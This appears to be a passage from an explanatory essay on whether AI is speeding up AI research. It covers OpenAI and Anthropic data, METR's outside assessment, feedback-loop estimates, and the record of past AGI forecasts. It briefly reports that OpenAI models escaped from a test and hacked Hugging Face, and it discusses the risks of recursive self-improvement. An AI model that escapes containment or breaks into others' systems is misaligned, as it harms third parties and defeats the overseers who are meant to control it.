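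The two lower rows measure the inputs to research, not its results, and a researcher may spend $2,400 a day on agents because nobody asks her to limit her spending. The upper rows are more informative, though OpenAI warned that part of the improvement might come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Success also varied widely with the type of task. Agents succeeded on their own at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but at only 25% of assignments to write code for the systems that run finished models.

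OpenAI also asked its researchers where their ideas had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the staff responsible for the main stage of training credited people with every central idea, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Some complained that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop", while one had no confidence that people would stay ahead of agents in ideas for much longer.

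OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of dangerous capability, including AI self-improvement. A model rates "High" if, compared with what researchers had in 2024, it helps as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical" requires fully automated AI research, or a whole generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. None of the models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reached High for self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra did, but the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Astra was the first model with that rating that OpenAI released to the public.

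OpenAI tested the models on tasks such as finding out why a real experiment had failed and cutting the time needed to train a small language model. In a separate poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer together with a model from 2024. That comparison is almost exactly the definition of High, which describes a very useful assistant. A company could have such an assistant for years without an intelligence explosion.

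### How people misjudge their own speed

Many of the most dramatic figures come from asking staff how much AI helps them. A trial that METR ran in early 2025 shows that such estimates can be wrong. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks that they needed to do anyway, in large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

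The slowdown is now out of date, because the tools have improved enormously since then. In February 2026 METR reported that programmers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others kept back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. The first trial's gap of about 40 percentage points between how much programmers thought AI sped them up and its measured effect is a more lasting finding, since nothing suggests that people have become better at judging their own speed.

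METR raised this problem in its May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its wording and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

By October, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

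People can also give an inflated answer without misjudging anything. Suppose a researcher uses Claude to make a chart in an hour that would otherwise have taken her two working days. She may honestly report a sixteenfold gain. But without Claude she wouldn't have made the chart, because it wasn't worth two days of work. It may have been worth only a little more than the hour she spent.

OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. This was a better question because it made people weigh agents against something they value. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive, far below 12 times. The question is still hypothetical, though, and a team might choose to lose its least productive members first.

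### From faster coding to faster research

Even a perfect measure of coding speed is not enough to work out how fast research goes, because coding is only part of the work. A researcher might spend 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, 12 waiting for experiments and studying the results, and 12 deciding what to try. If AI made the coding ten times as fast, her week's work would take 25.6 hours, so she would be about 1.6 times as fast overall. Instant coding would raise that only to 1.7.

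She could use the spare time to run more projects at once, but they would all need chips. Under the economists' formula for researchers and experimental compute, if staff become 12 times as productive while compute stays the same, research effort rises 1.8-fold when the two are strong complements (σ = 0.5), 3.5-fold when σ is 1 and fivefold when they are good substitutes (σ = 2). So even if the Slack polls are right, Anthropic's research could be going less than twice as fast as before.

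Kirgis and colleagues directly tested the gap between coding and research in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have seen the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers judged the finished work and rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

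Two papers are a very small sample, the models are already out of date, and the original researchers may have preferred their own approach. But the result agrees with what OpenAI's staff said about research taste. An agent that can build any experiment but chooses poor ones is most useful when a person with good judgment does the choosing, which is roughly how both companies say they use AI.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

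The most thorough outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, estimates of how efficient the algorithms had become, and staff surveys. They also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it thought too sensitive. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

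METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate includes three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. The estimate in Anthropic's own technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 had been 1.7, and METR attributed the difference to the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

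METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration, and was confident that it was not faster growth in training compute. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but could not explain why it lasted so long. The timing is also consistent with AI being the cause, since the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. One researcher told METR that Anthropic was finding promising directions because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

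On that guess, AI accounted for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72, which by itself would raise the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting people, but METR saw some signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or algorithmic improvements would prevent further progress over the following 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

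### Doubts about the doubling

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's conclusions depended on the removed material, which they did. Readers of the public version therefore cannot check much of the argument.

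Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a reasonable defence if the methods work, but the secrecy also prevents researchers at rival companies, the people best placed to find a mistake, from looking for one.

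The published estimate is less robust than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval covers only random error within one analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied the analysis, although 80,000 Hours says that almost every version came out near 2. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

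METR said the number may be lower because the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's older models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do. A simpler possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. Mowshowitz points out that it used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's original index, and that by November the two companies' best models were about equal. A company that copies its rivals' proven methods can improve quickly for a while without any help from AI. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and says he ended up convinced.

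Ord reached 1.4 in a different way. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If we allow for that jump, the rest of the line is less steep. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were only the part Anthropic let it publish. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Ord's point is therefore a good objection to the published case, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can tell how much it weakens the case that includes the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected to find much acceleration, which counts in METR's favour.

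The index also covers only tasks whose answers are easy to check, which AI learns best, so it may exaggerate overall progress. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But tests can also miss real gains. METR observes that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not begun to rise much faster, even though AI has begun to settle famous open problems.

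The rate of progress can double without continuing to rise. METR thinks the speed-up may itself be increasing, but a single year of scores can't establish this. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on the index and gained 19 in the past year. The rate may have been a steady 19 points a year, or it may have climbed evenly from 10 to 28. After six months, the two paths are little more than two points apart, a gap that the scatter between models can easily hide. Yet by the end of the year, the company is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace on the steady path and 2.8 times on the climbing one.

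### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had promised to take extra precautions once AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its public risk report of August 2026, it estimated a speedup of less than a factor of two. According to 80,000 Hours, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. No measurement of this kind is accurate enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

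METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as reported in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

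McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. Later that month, the company said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed its threshold, based on the current pace and its expectations for its next models. A false statement in such a filing can bring legal penalties, so investors and critics can give the claim more weight than a blog post. Anthropic does not claim that the loop now runs without people. On 30 November, Dario Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

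### How strong the feedback is

Naam said in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If that is right, each improvement leads to 0.1 to 0.2 further improvements, and feedback raises total progress by 11% to 25%.

METR's later figures allow a rough comparison. Part of AI progress comes from ever larger training runs, which AI research assistants don't speed up much. If better software normally accounts for half of progress, an overall pace of 1.72 times normal means that software is improving 2.4 times as fast, because the training runs contribute no more than before. A loop of constant strength *k* eventually raises the pace of software progress by a factor of 1/(1 − k), so we can calculate *k* from that pace. The table assumes that AI causes 80% of the acceleration in every row.

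| Overall pace compared with before | Pace due to AI alone | Pace of software progress | Implied loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low figure) | 1.24 | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| 1.4 (Ord, or all developers) | 1.32 | 1.6 | 0.39 |
| 1.9 (METR's central estimate) | 1.72 | 2.4 | 0.59 |
| 3 (METR's high figure) | 2.60 | 4.2 | 0.76 |

All of these values are above Naam's estimate but below the 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration. The central value is close to the 0.56 that follows from Cunningham and colleagues' main assumptions, though the agreement is partly luck. The calculation also assumes that the pace has settled, but the models and the ways people used them were changing every month. If the strength rises as AI takes over more of the work, it could go from 0.59 in October to above 1 a year later.

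Naam returned to the subject in November, after OpenAI published its October figures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing far shorter tasks than the charts imply. He also says that the length of the real OpenAI tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had projected.

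OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If we treat the two groups of tasks as about three and six hours long and draw the usual S-shaped curve through them, the horizon on real tasks at 50% reliability rose from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October. That is far below the 16 hours or more that Mythos Preview reached on METR's own tasks, so Naam is right about the level. But the horizon doubled every five months, which is close to METR's trend. On the same curves, the horizon at 80% reliability hardly grew, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October.

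The agents thus seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Two success rates per month are too few to be sure of this, particularly for tasks much shorter than two hours, where the curves are extrapolated. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as they improved, which would hide some of the progress. If the pattern is real, its importance depends on how people use the agents. A researcher who can quickly spot a bad result gains a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time. A company that wants research to run without people needs long chains of steps to succeed. If each step is 80% reliable, ten steps all succeed only about 11% of the time, unless the agent notices and fixes its mistakes.

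Chan and colleagues take a position between Naam's and that of the forecasters who expect an explosion soon. Their September 2026 paper carries unusual weight because its co-authors include not only Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic but also Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning who have no such companies to promote. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. They wrote before METR's assessment came out, so their view that AI was approaching the threshold did not rely on it.

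### Extrapolating from METR's figure

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project responded with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It put AI's contribution at 1.7 times the historical pace, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, and stressed that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If software progress has to run 2.4 times as fast, and research effort is the square root of labour times compute, staff would need to be nearly six times as productive.

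They used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, meaning AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI.

| Method | What it extends into the future | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | the recent rate of improvement, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff productivity | self-reported gains, growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
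| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude does | late 2027 |
| Gain per index point | the rising benefit to research of each extra point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | AI's feedback on its own software, assuming that it runs away | some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | runs of the group's main model that match METR's figure | February 2027 |

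The research taste method is the simplest. It estimates how good AI already is at choosing and interpreting experiments, and how long AI will take, at the recent pace of improvement, to surpass the best people. It leaves out any further speed-up from automation. The result is one of two dates, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty about the starting values.

The productivity method relies on the kind of self-reports that METR considers very weak. Lifland and colleagues accept that these may be too optimistic, but think that assuming exponential growth may be too cautious. The trend in the gain per index point leads to December 2027 if staff reports of past gains are accurate. If AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago, its benefit must have grown faster since then, and the date moves up to July.

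By Anthropic's automation levels, the share of research that Claude leads rose from about 1% to 26% in six months. Such a short series is consistent with different forecasts. A straight line through the two values reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve passes 90% in early 2027. Neither curve reflects how hard the remaining tasks are to automate. If they include choosing the research direction, which people still did in the autumn of 2026, the last 10% could take longer than all the rest.

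The filtered model is the only method that uses a full account of how automation feeds back into progress. Lifland and colleagues ran their existing model many times with different settings and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In half of those runs, the superhuman AI researcher arrives by February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the arrival dates moved later because the remaining runs had slower growth between the two months.

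Filtering treats METR's estimate as certain. Before the assessment, even the most aggressive version of the model put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November below 4%. If a finding like METR's is five times as likely when the true speed-up is that large as when it is smaller, the chance should rise from 4% to about 17%, and most of the weight should stay on runs with slower progress. Lifland and colleagues could fairly answer that such a surprising result is also evidence against the model. They looked for what had gone wrong with it and reached no strong conclusion. But if the model was badly wrong about 2026, the few runs that happened to match METR's figure are an unreliable guide to 2027.

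The similar dates also support one another less than they seem to, because several methods draw on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic was mostly catching up with OpenAI, several of the dates would move later together. METR's assessment was also the largest single influence on the group's overall forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027.

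## How the dated forecasts have fared, 1965 to 2026

Critics often complain that these futurists always place the intelligence explosion a few decades away. They say each generation expects to live to see it, and the next generation sets a later date. The table lists some well-known forecasts against which to check this complaint. Their milestones range from a machine that can pass for a person in conversation to one far beyond any human, so two forecasts with the same date may be for very different events.

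| Author | Made | Milestone | Date given | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | machines that can do any work a person can | by 1985 | wrong |
| Good | 1965 | an ultraintelligent machine | more likely than not by 2000 | wrong |
| Vinge | 1993 | greater than human intelligence | between 2005 and 2030 | open |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | a machine that passes the Turing test | 2029 | open |
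| Yudkowsky | 1999 | a working seed AI (a target, not an estimate) | 2005 to 2010 | missed |
| Singularity Institute | about 2001 | its own AI surpasses humans | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 to 2010 | wrong |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | the singularity | 2045 | open |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | models that do the work of an AI researcher | by the end of 2027 | open |
| Anthropic | 2025 | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields | late 2026 or early 2027 | open |
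| *AI 2027* | 2025 | a superhuman coder | March 2027 | open |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | superintelligence | around the end of 2027 | open |

The forecasters looked two to forty years ahead, and some have not changed their dates. Kurzweil first predicted 2029 thirty years in advance and repeated the date in 2024. For more than a decade, Legg has given roughly even odds of AGI by 2028. The complaint that forecasters keep pushing the date later is therefore unfair to them, though it may still fit the field as a whole.

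Every date in the table that has passed was wrong, because nobody has reached any of these milestones. This is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems. A forecast that puts an event too late can't fail until the event happens, so any list of failed forecasts compiled before then will make forecasters look as if they are always too early.

Some forecasters also made predictions that we can already check. Kurzweil expected a thousand dollars to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2020. A graphics card that Nvidia sold for about $700 that year performed about 3 × 10¹³ per second at standard precision, so a thousand dollars bought less than a hundredth of what he forecast. AI programs can use less precise, faster arithmetic, but that closes only part of the gap. His date for human-level AI could still be right, because companies have spent far more on each system than he assumed.

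Aschenbrenner expected secret algorithms to give American companies a lasting lead. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks this as wrong, because the best Chinese models were only three to six months behind. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* says that Anthropic's forecast will probably be clearly shown to be wrong by the middle of 2027.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

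In 2012 Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute published "How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To". They used a collection of 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. A forecast of about 20 years is convenient because it is near enough to interest an audience, but few people will remember to check it. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age.

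Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates looked much like laymen's, and like those of predictions that had already failed, which would mean that expertise helped little. But AI Impacts later traced the comparison to a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The two had counted 62 predictions as expert ones because of an entry in a column marked "expert authority", which recorded how people had reached their dates, not whether they were experts. An AI researcher who worked out a date from a model could therefore have been counted as a layman.

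AI Impacts sorted the predictors by profession and found that AGI researchers and futurists gave clearly earlier dates than other AI researchers. We should expect this if people go into AGI research because they think it will succeed soon. AI Impacts also argued that people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a date. The clustering doesn't depend on the misread column, but it may partly reflect who chooses to make predictions.

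### Asking the researchers

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts reduced that problem by surveying everyone who had published at the main AI conferences. It asked them when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Researchers who replied | Even chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
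| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

Over seven years the expected wait fell by 21 years, three times as much as the passage of time alone would have shortened it, so the forecast date moved earlier instead of receding. But by 2023 the wait had shrunk to the range that Armstrong and Sotala had found to be very popular.

The wording of the question affected the answers even more than the year of the survey did. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines could fully automate every occupation, and their median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for machines that beat people at every task. The two dates should have been close, since such a machine could surely do every job. Between 15% and 21% of the researchers contacted replied in each wave. The medians show which way opinion has moved, but they are poor guides to an actual date.

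AI Impacts also asked researchers about the argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress will become more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% thought the chances about even, and half thought it unlikely. In the two later waves, slightly more than half gave it at least an even chance. Researchers had moved their forecasts of when AI will arrive 14 years earlier, but their views of the argument had hardly changed. This suggests that they treat the arrival date and the likelihood of an intelligence explosion as separate questions.

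The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median chance of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

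Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, give much earlier dates for easier milestones. In July 2026 their median date for "weakly general AI" was August 2028. This milestone requires a single system to pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and master an old video game. Their median for "general AI", which would have to pass a harder Turing test, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a model car, was October 2032. An AI could meet either standard without being able to run a research project, so the gap between 2028 and 2050 is at least partly due to different definitions.

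### Forecasts that were too late

Narrower achievements provide a better test for pessimists, because AI has already managed many of them. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and so might be too bored to play. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could only play chess. Also in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took 19.

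Large groups have made the same kind of mistake. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to need about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, an American mathematics contest for undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6%.

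Cautious members of the group have also underestimated progress. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms to estimate when AI would transform the world, and her median was about 2050. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander as saying that she came close on spending and chip prices but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was 200%. At 200% a year, algorithms become 243 times as efficient in five years, rather than 3.7 times. More recently, according to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to make AI research only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026.

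Forecasters can also expect too much progress on one measure and too little on another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a survey of predictions for that year. Respondents expected AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by December, and the best model scored 81%. But they underestimated the AI companies' revenue by about half.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

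Few forecasters have left as full a record as the AI Futures Project. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's median forecasts for the arrival of AGI back to 2018 and Lifland's back to 2021. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The April 2026 figures below subtract a year and a half because the two men said their medians had moved earlier by that much.

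| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when he published a scenario set in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was still the year he thought most likely, and suggests reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. The most likely year usually comes before the median in such forecasts, because AI can't arrive much sooner than expected but could arrive decades later.

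Journalists missed this distinction when the group published its new model in December 2025. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years, with superintelligence in 2034. AI Futures Project objected that journalists had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median-based result from the new one, and had mistaken Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's. The objection is correct, but the reported delay was close to the actual change in the two men's forecasts. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's three and a half.

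Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reversed direction, bringing Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. After seeing new time horizons from METR, both men thought that horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings his date forward by about six months.

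By August they had a second way to estimate the date, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast. On those guesses, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder in May 2028. If AI made coding only 1.2 times as fast, which METR's last trial could not rule out, the date would move to May 2029.

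Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, combined this method with others based on time horizons and company revenue. This gave median dates for an automated coder of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo was encouraged that the three methods agreed so well. But he had chosen the settings for all three, and the group admitted that its existing views might have influenced such choices.

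Lifland's estimate was very uncertain, with a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070. Yet METR's assessment brought all the forecasts close together in November. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than an automated coder, had been about 2030, but he and his colleagues now expected one in 2027. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, depending on the author. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

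Others issued even more urgent warnings that month. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or somebody will overthrow the government. Because he gives no probability, his warning will be hard to score if nothing happens by May 2027.

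### How AI 2027 scored

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace it had predicted in its AI 2027 scenario, and that most of the events it had described were on schedule.

| Measure | Predicted in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
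| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall grade of 65% gives equal weight to each category, such as computing power or revenue. Averaging the individual predictions instead raises it to 75%, because almost half of them concerned computing power, which grew roughly on schedule. An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, put events only about a month behind the scenario in September 2025, but it covered the earliest and easiest predictions.

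Second Thoughts raises a more serious objection. The scenario is about AI speeding up AI research, and the authors' own estimate on that measure was only 17% of what they had predicted. The higher grade came mainly from test scores and data centres. One author replied that company revenue, which does reflect practical usefulness, had since overtaken the prediction.

In August the group raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the increase may not reflect faster progress, because the group had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 test scores, which had been among its worst misses. The group also acknowledged that, contrary to the story, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects and American companies were less secure than OpenBrain was by that point.

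### Responsive or unstable?

Forecasters should revise their dates as new evidence arrives. The group published its reasons for each revision, and moved its dates both later and earlier. But a forecaster who makes full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because she would already have made it. Kokotajlo's dates got later throughout 2025 and then earlier throughout 2026. These runs suggest that he reacted to each trend too slowly, though two runs could easily be luck. Mowshowitz similarly criticizes the November revision, arguing that forecasters were mostly making changes they should have made months before.

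Forecasters can also be tested for revising their probabilities too much. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening by a fixed date. If her probabilities are sound, the squares of all her later changes should add up to 0.25 on average by the time the outcome is known. A swing of 20 percentage points adds 0.04, so ten such swings add 0.4, and a forecaster who regularly makes that many is overreacting to noise. The AI Futures Project publishes full probability curves, so outsiders could run this test if it kept its milestones fixed. So far its featured milestone has changed from a superhuman coder to an automated coder, and then to a superhuman AI researcher.

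The clearest sign of instability is the change in the group's estimate of how much AI contributes to research. Early in 2026 the group thought the contribution was far behind the scenario, and by November it thought the contribution was five months ahead. AI may have become that much more useful in a few months, but at least some of the change probably reflects how poorly anyone can measure the contribution. Forecasts that rely on it will keep shifting until it can be measured more reliably.

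Since August, the group has also made its forecasts conditional on AI companies going as fast as they technically can. This separates a technical question from a political one, but it makes the forecasts harder to score. If there is no superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, critics will call the forecast wrong, and the group may be able to answer that the companies slowed down.

### Claims that the singularity has arrived

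Some industry leaders say that the intelligence explosion has already begun. In June 2025 Altman claimed to see "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he distinguished it from AI rewriting its own code with no human help (Fortune, 2025). He went further in July 2026, saying on a podcast, "We’re now, like, in the singularity". He said this days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026).

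Musk had said the same a few weeks before, and Hassabis had spoken in May of the "foothills of the singularity", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, traces Musk's claim back to January 2026 and, before that, to 2017.

Marcus complains that none of these men has defined the word. He also argues that people can still switch AI off, and that employers who boast of replacing staff with AI keep quietly rehiring them. His first point is the strongest, because nobody can check a claim without knowing what would make it false. The rehiring is weaker evidence because it concerns companies that use AI, not AI research.

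The hack doesn't settle the matter either. It showed that AI agents can be dangerous and hard to contain, but breaking into a company's computers doesn't show that an agent can build a better agent. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, regard the incident as a security failure at OpenAI and reject the idea that AI is catching up with people on a single scale of intelligence.

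Bostrom is more sympathetic, and sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. But he says today's AI still can't keep learning from experience, so working with it is like having a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. He also compares the singularity to a black hole, whose point of no return a traveller could cross without noticing. On his view, people might not be able to tell when they had entered the singularity, which is a reason to distrust confident denials as well as Altman's announcement.

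Altman's own company has published data that fit his claim badly. Mother Jones reports that in November OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, on a measure similar to the one that had nearly doubled at Anthropic. Altman may sincerely feel that he is living through a singularity, if the word means change too fast for people to follow, but OpenAI's figures show no runaway feedback. Marcus doubts there will ever be one moment that people call the singularity, and says that if there is, it won't come this decade.

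## How the group proposes to prepare, 2025 and 2026

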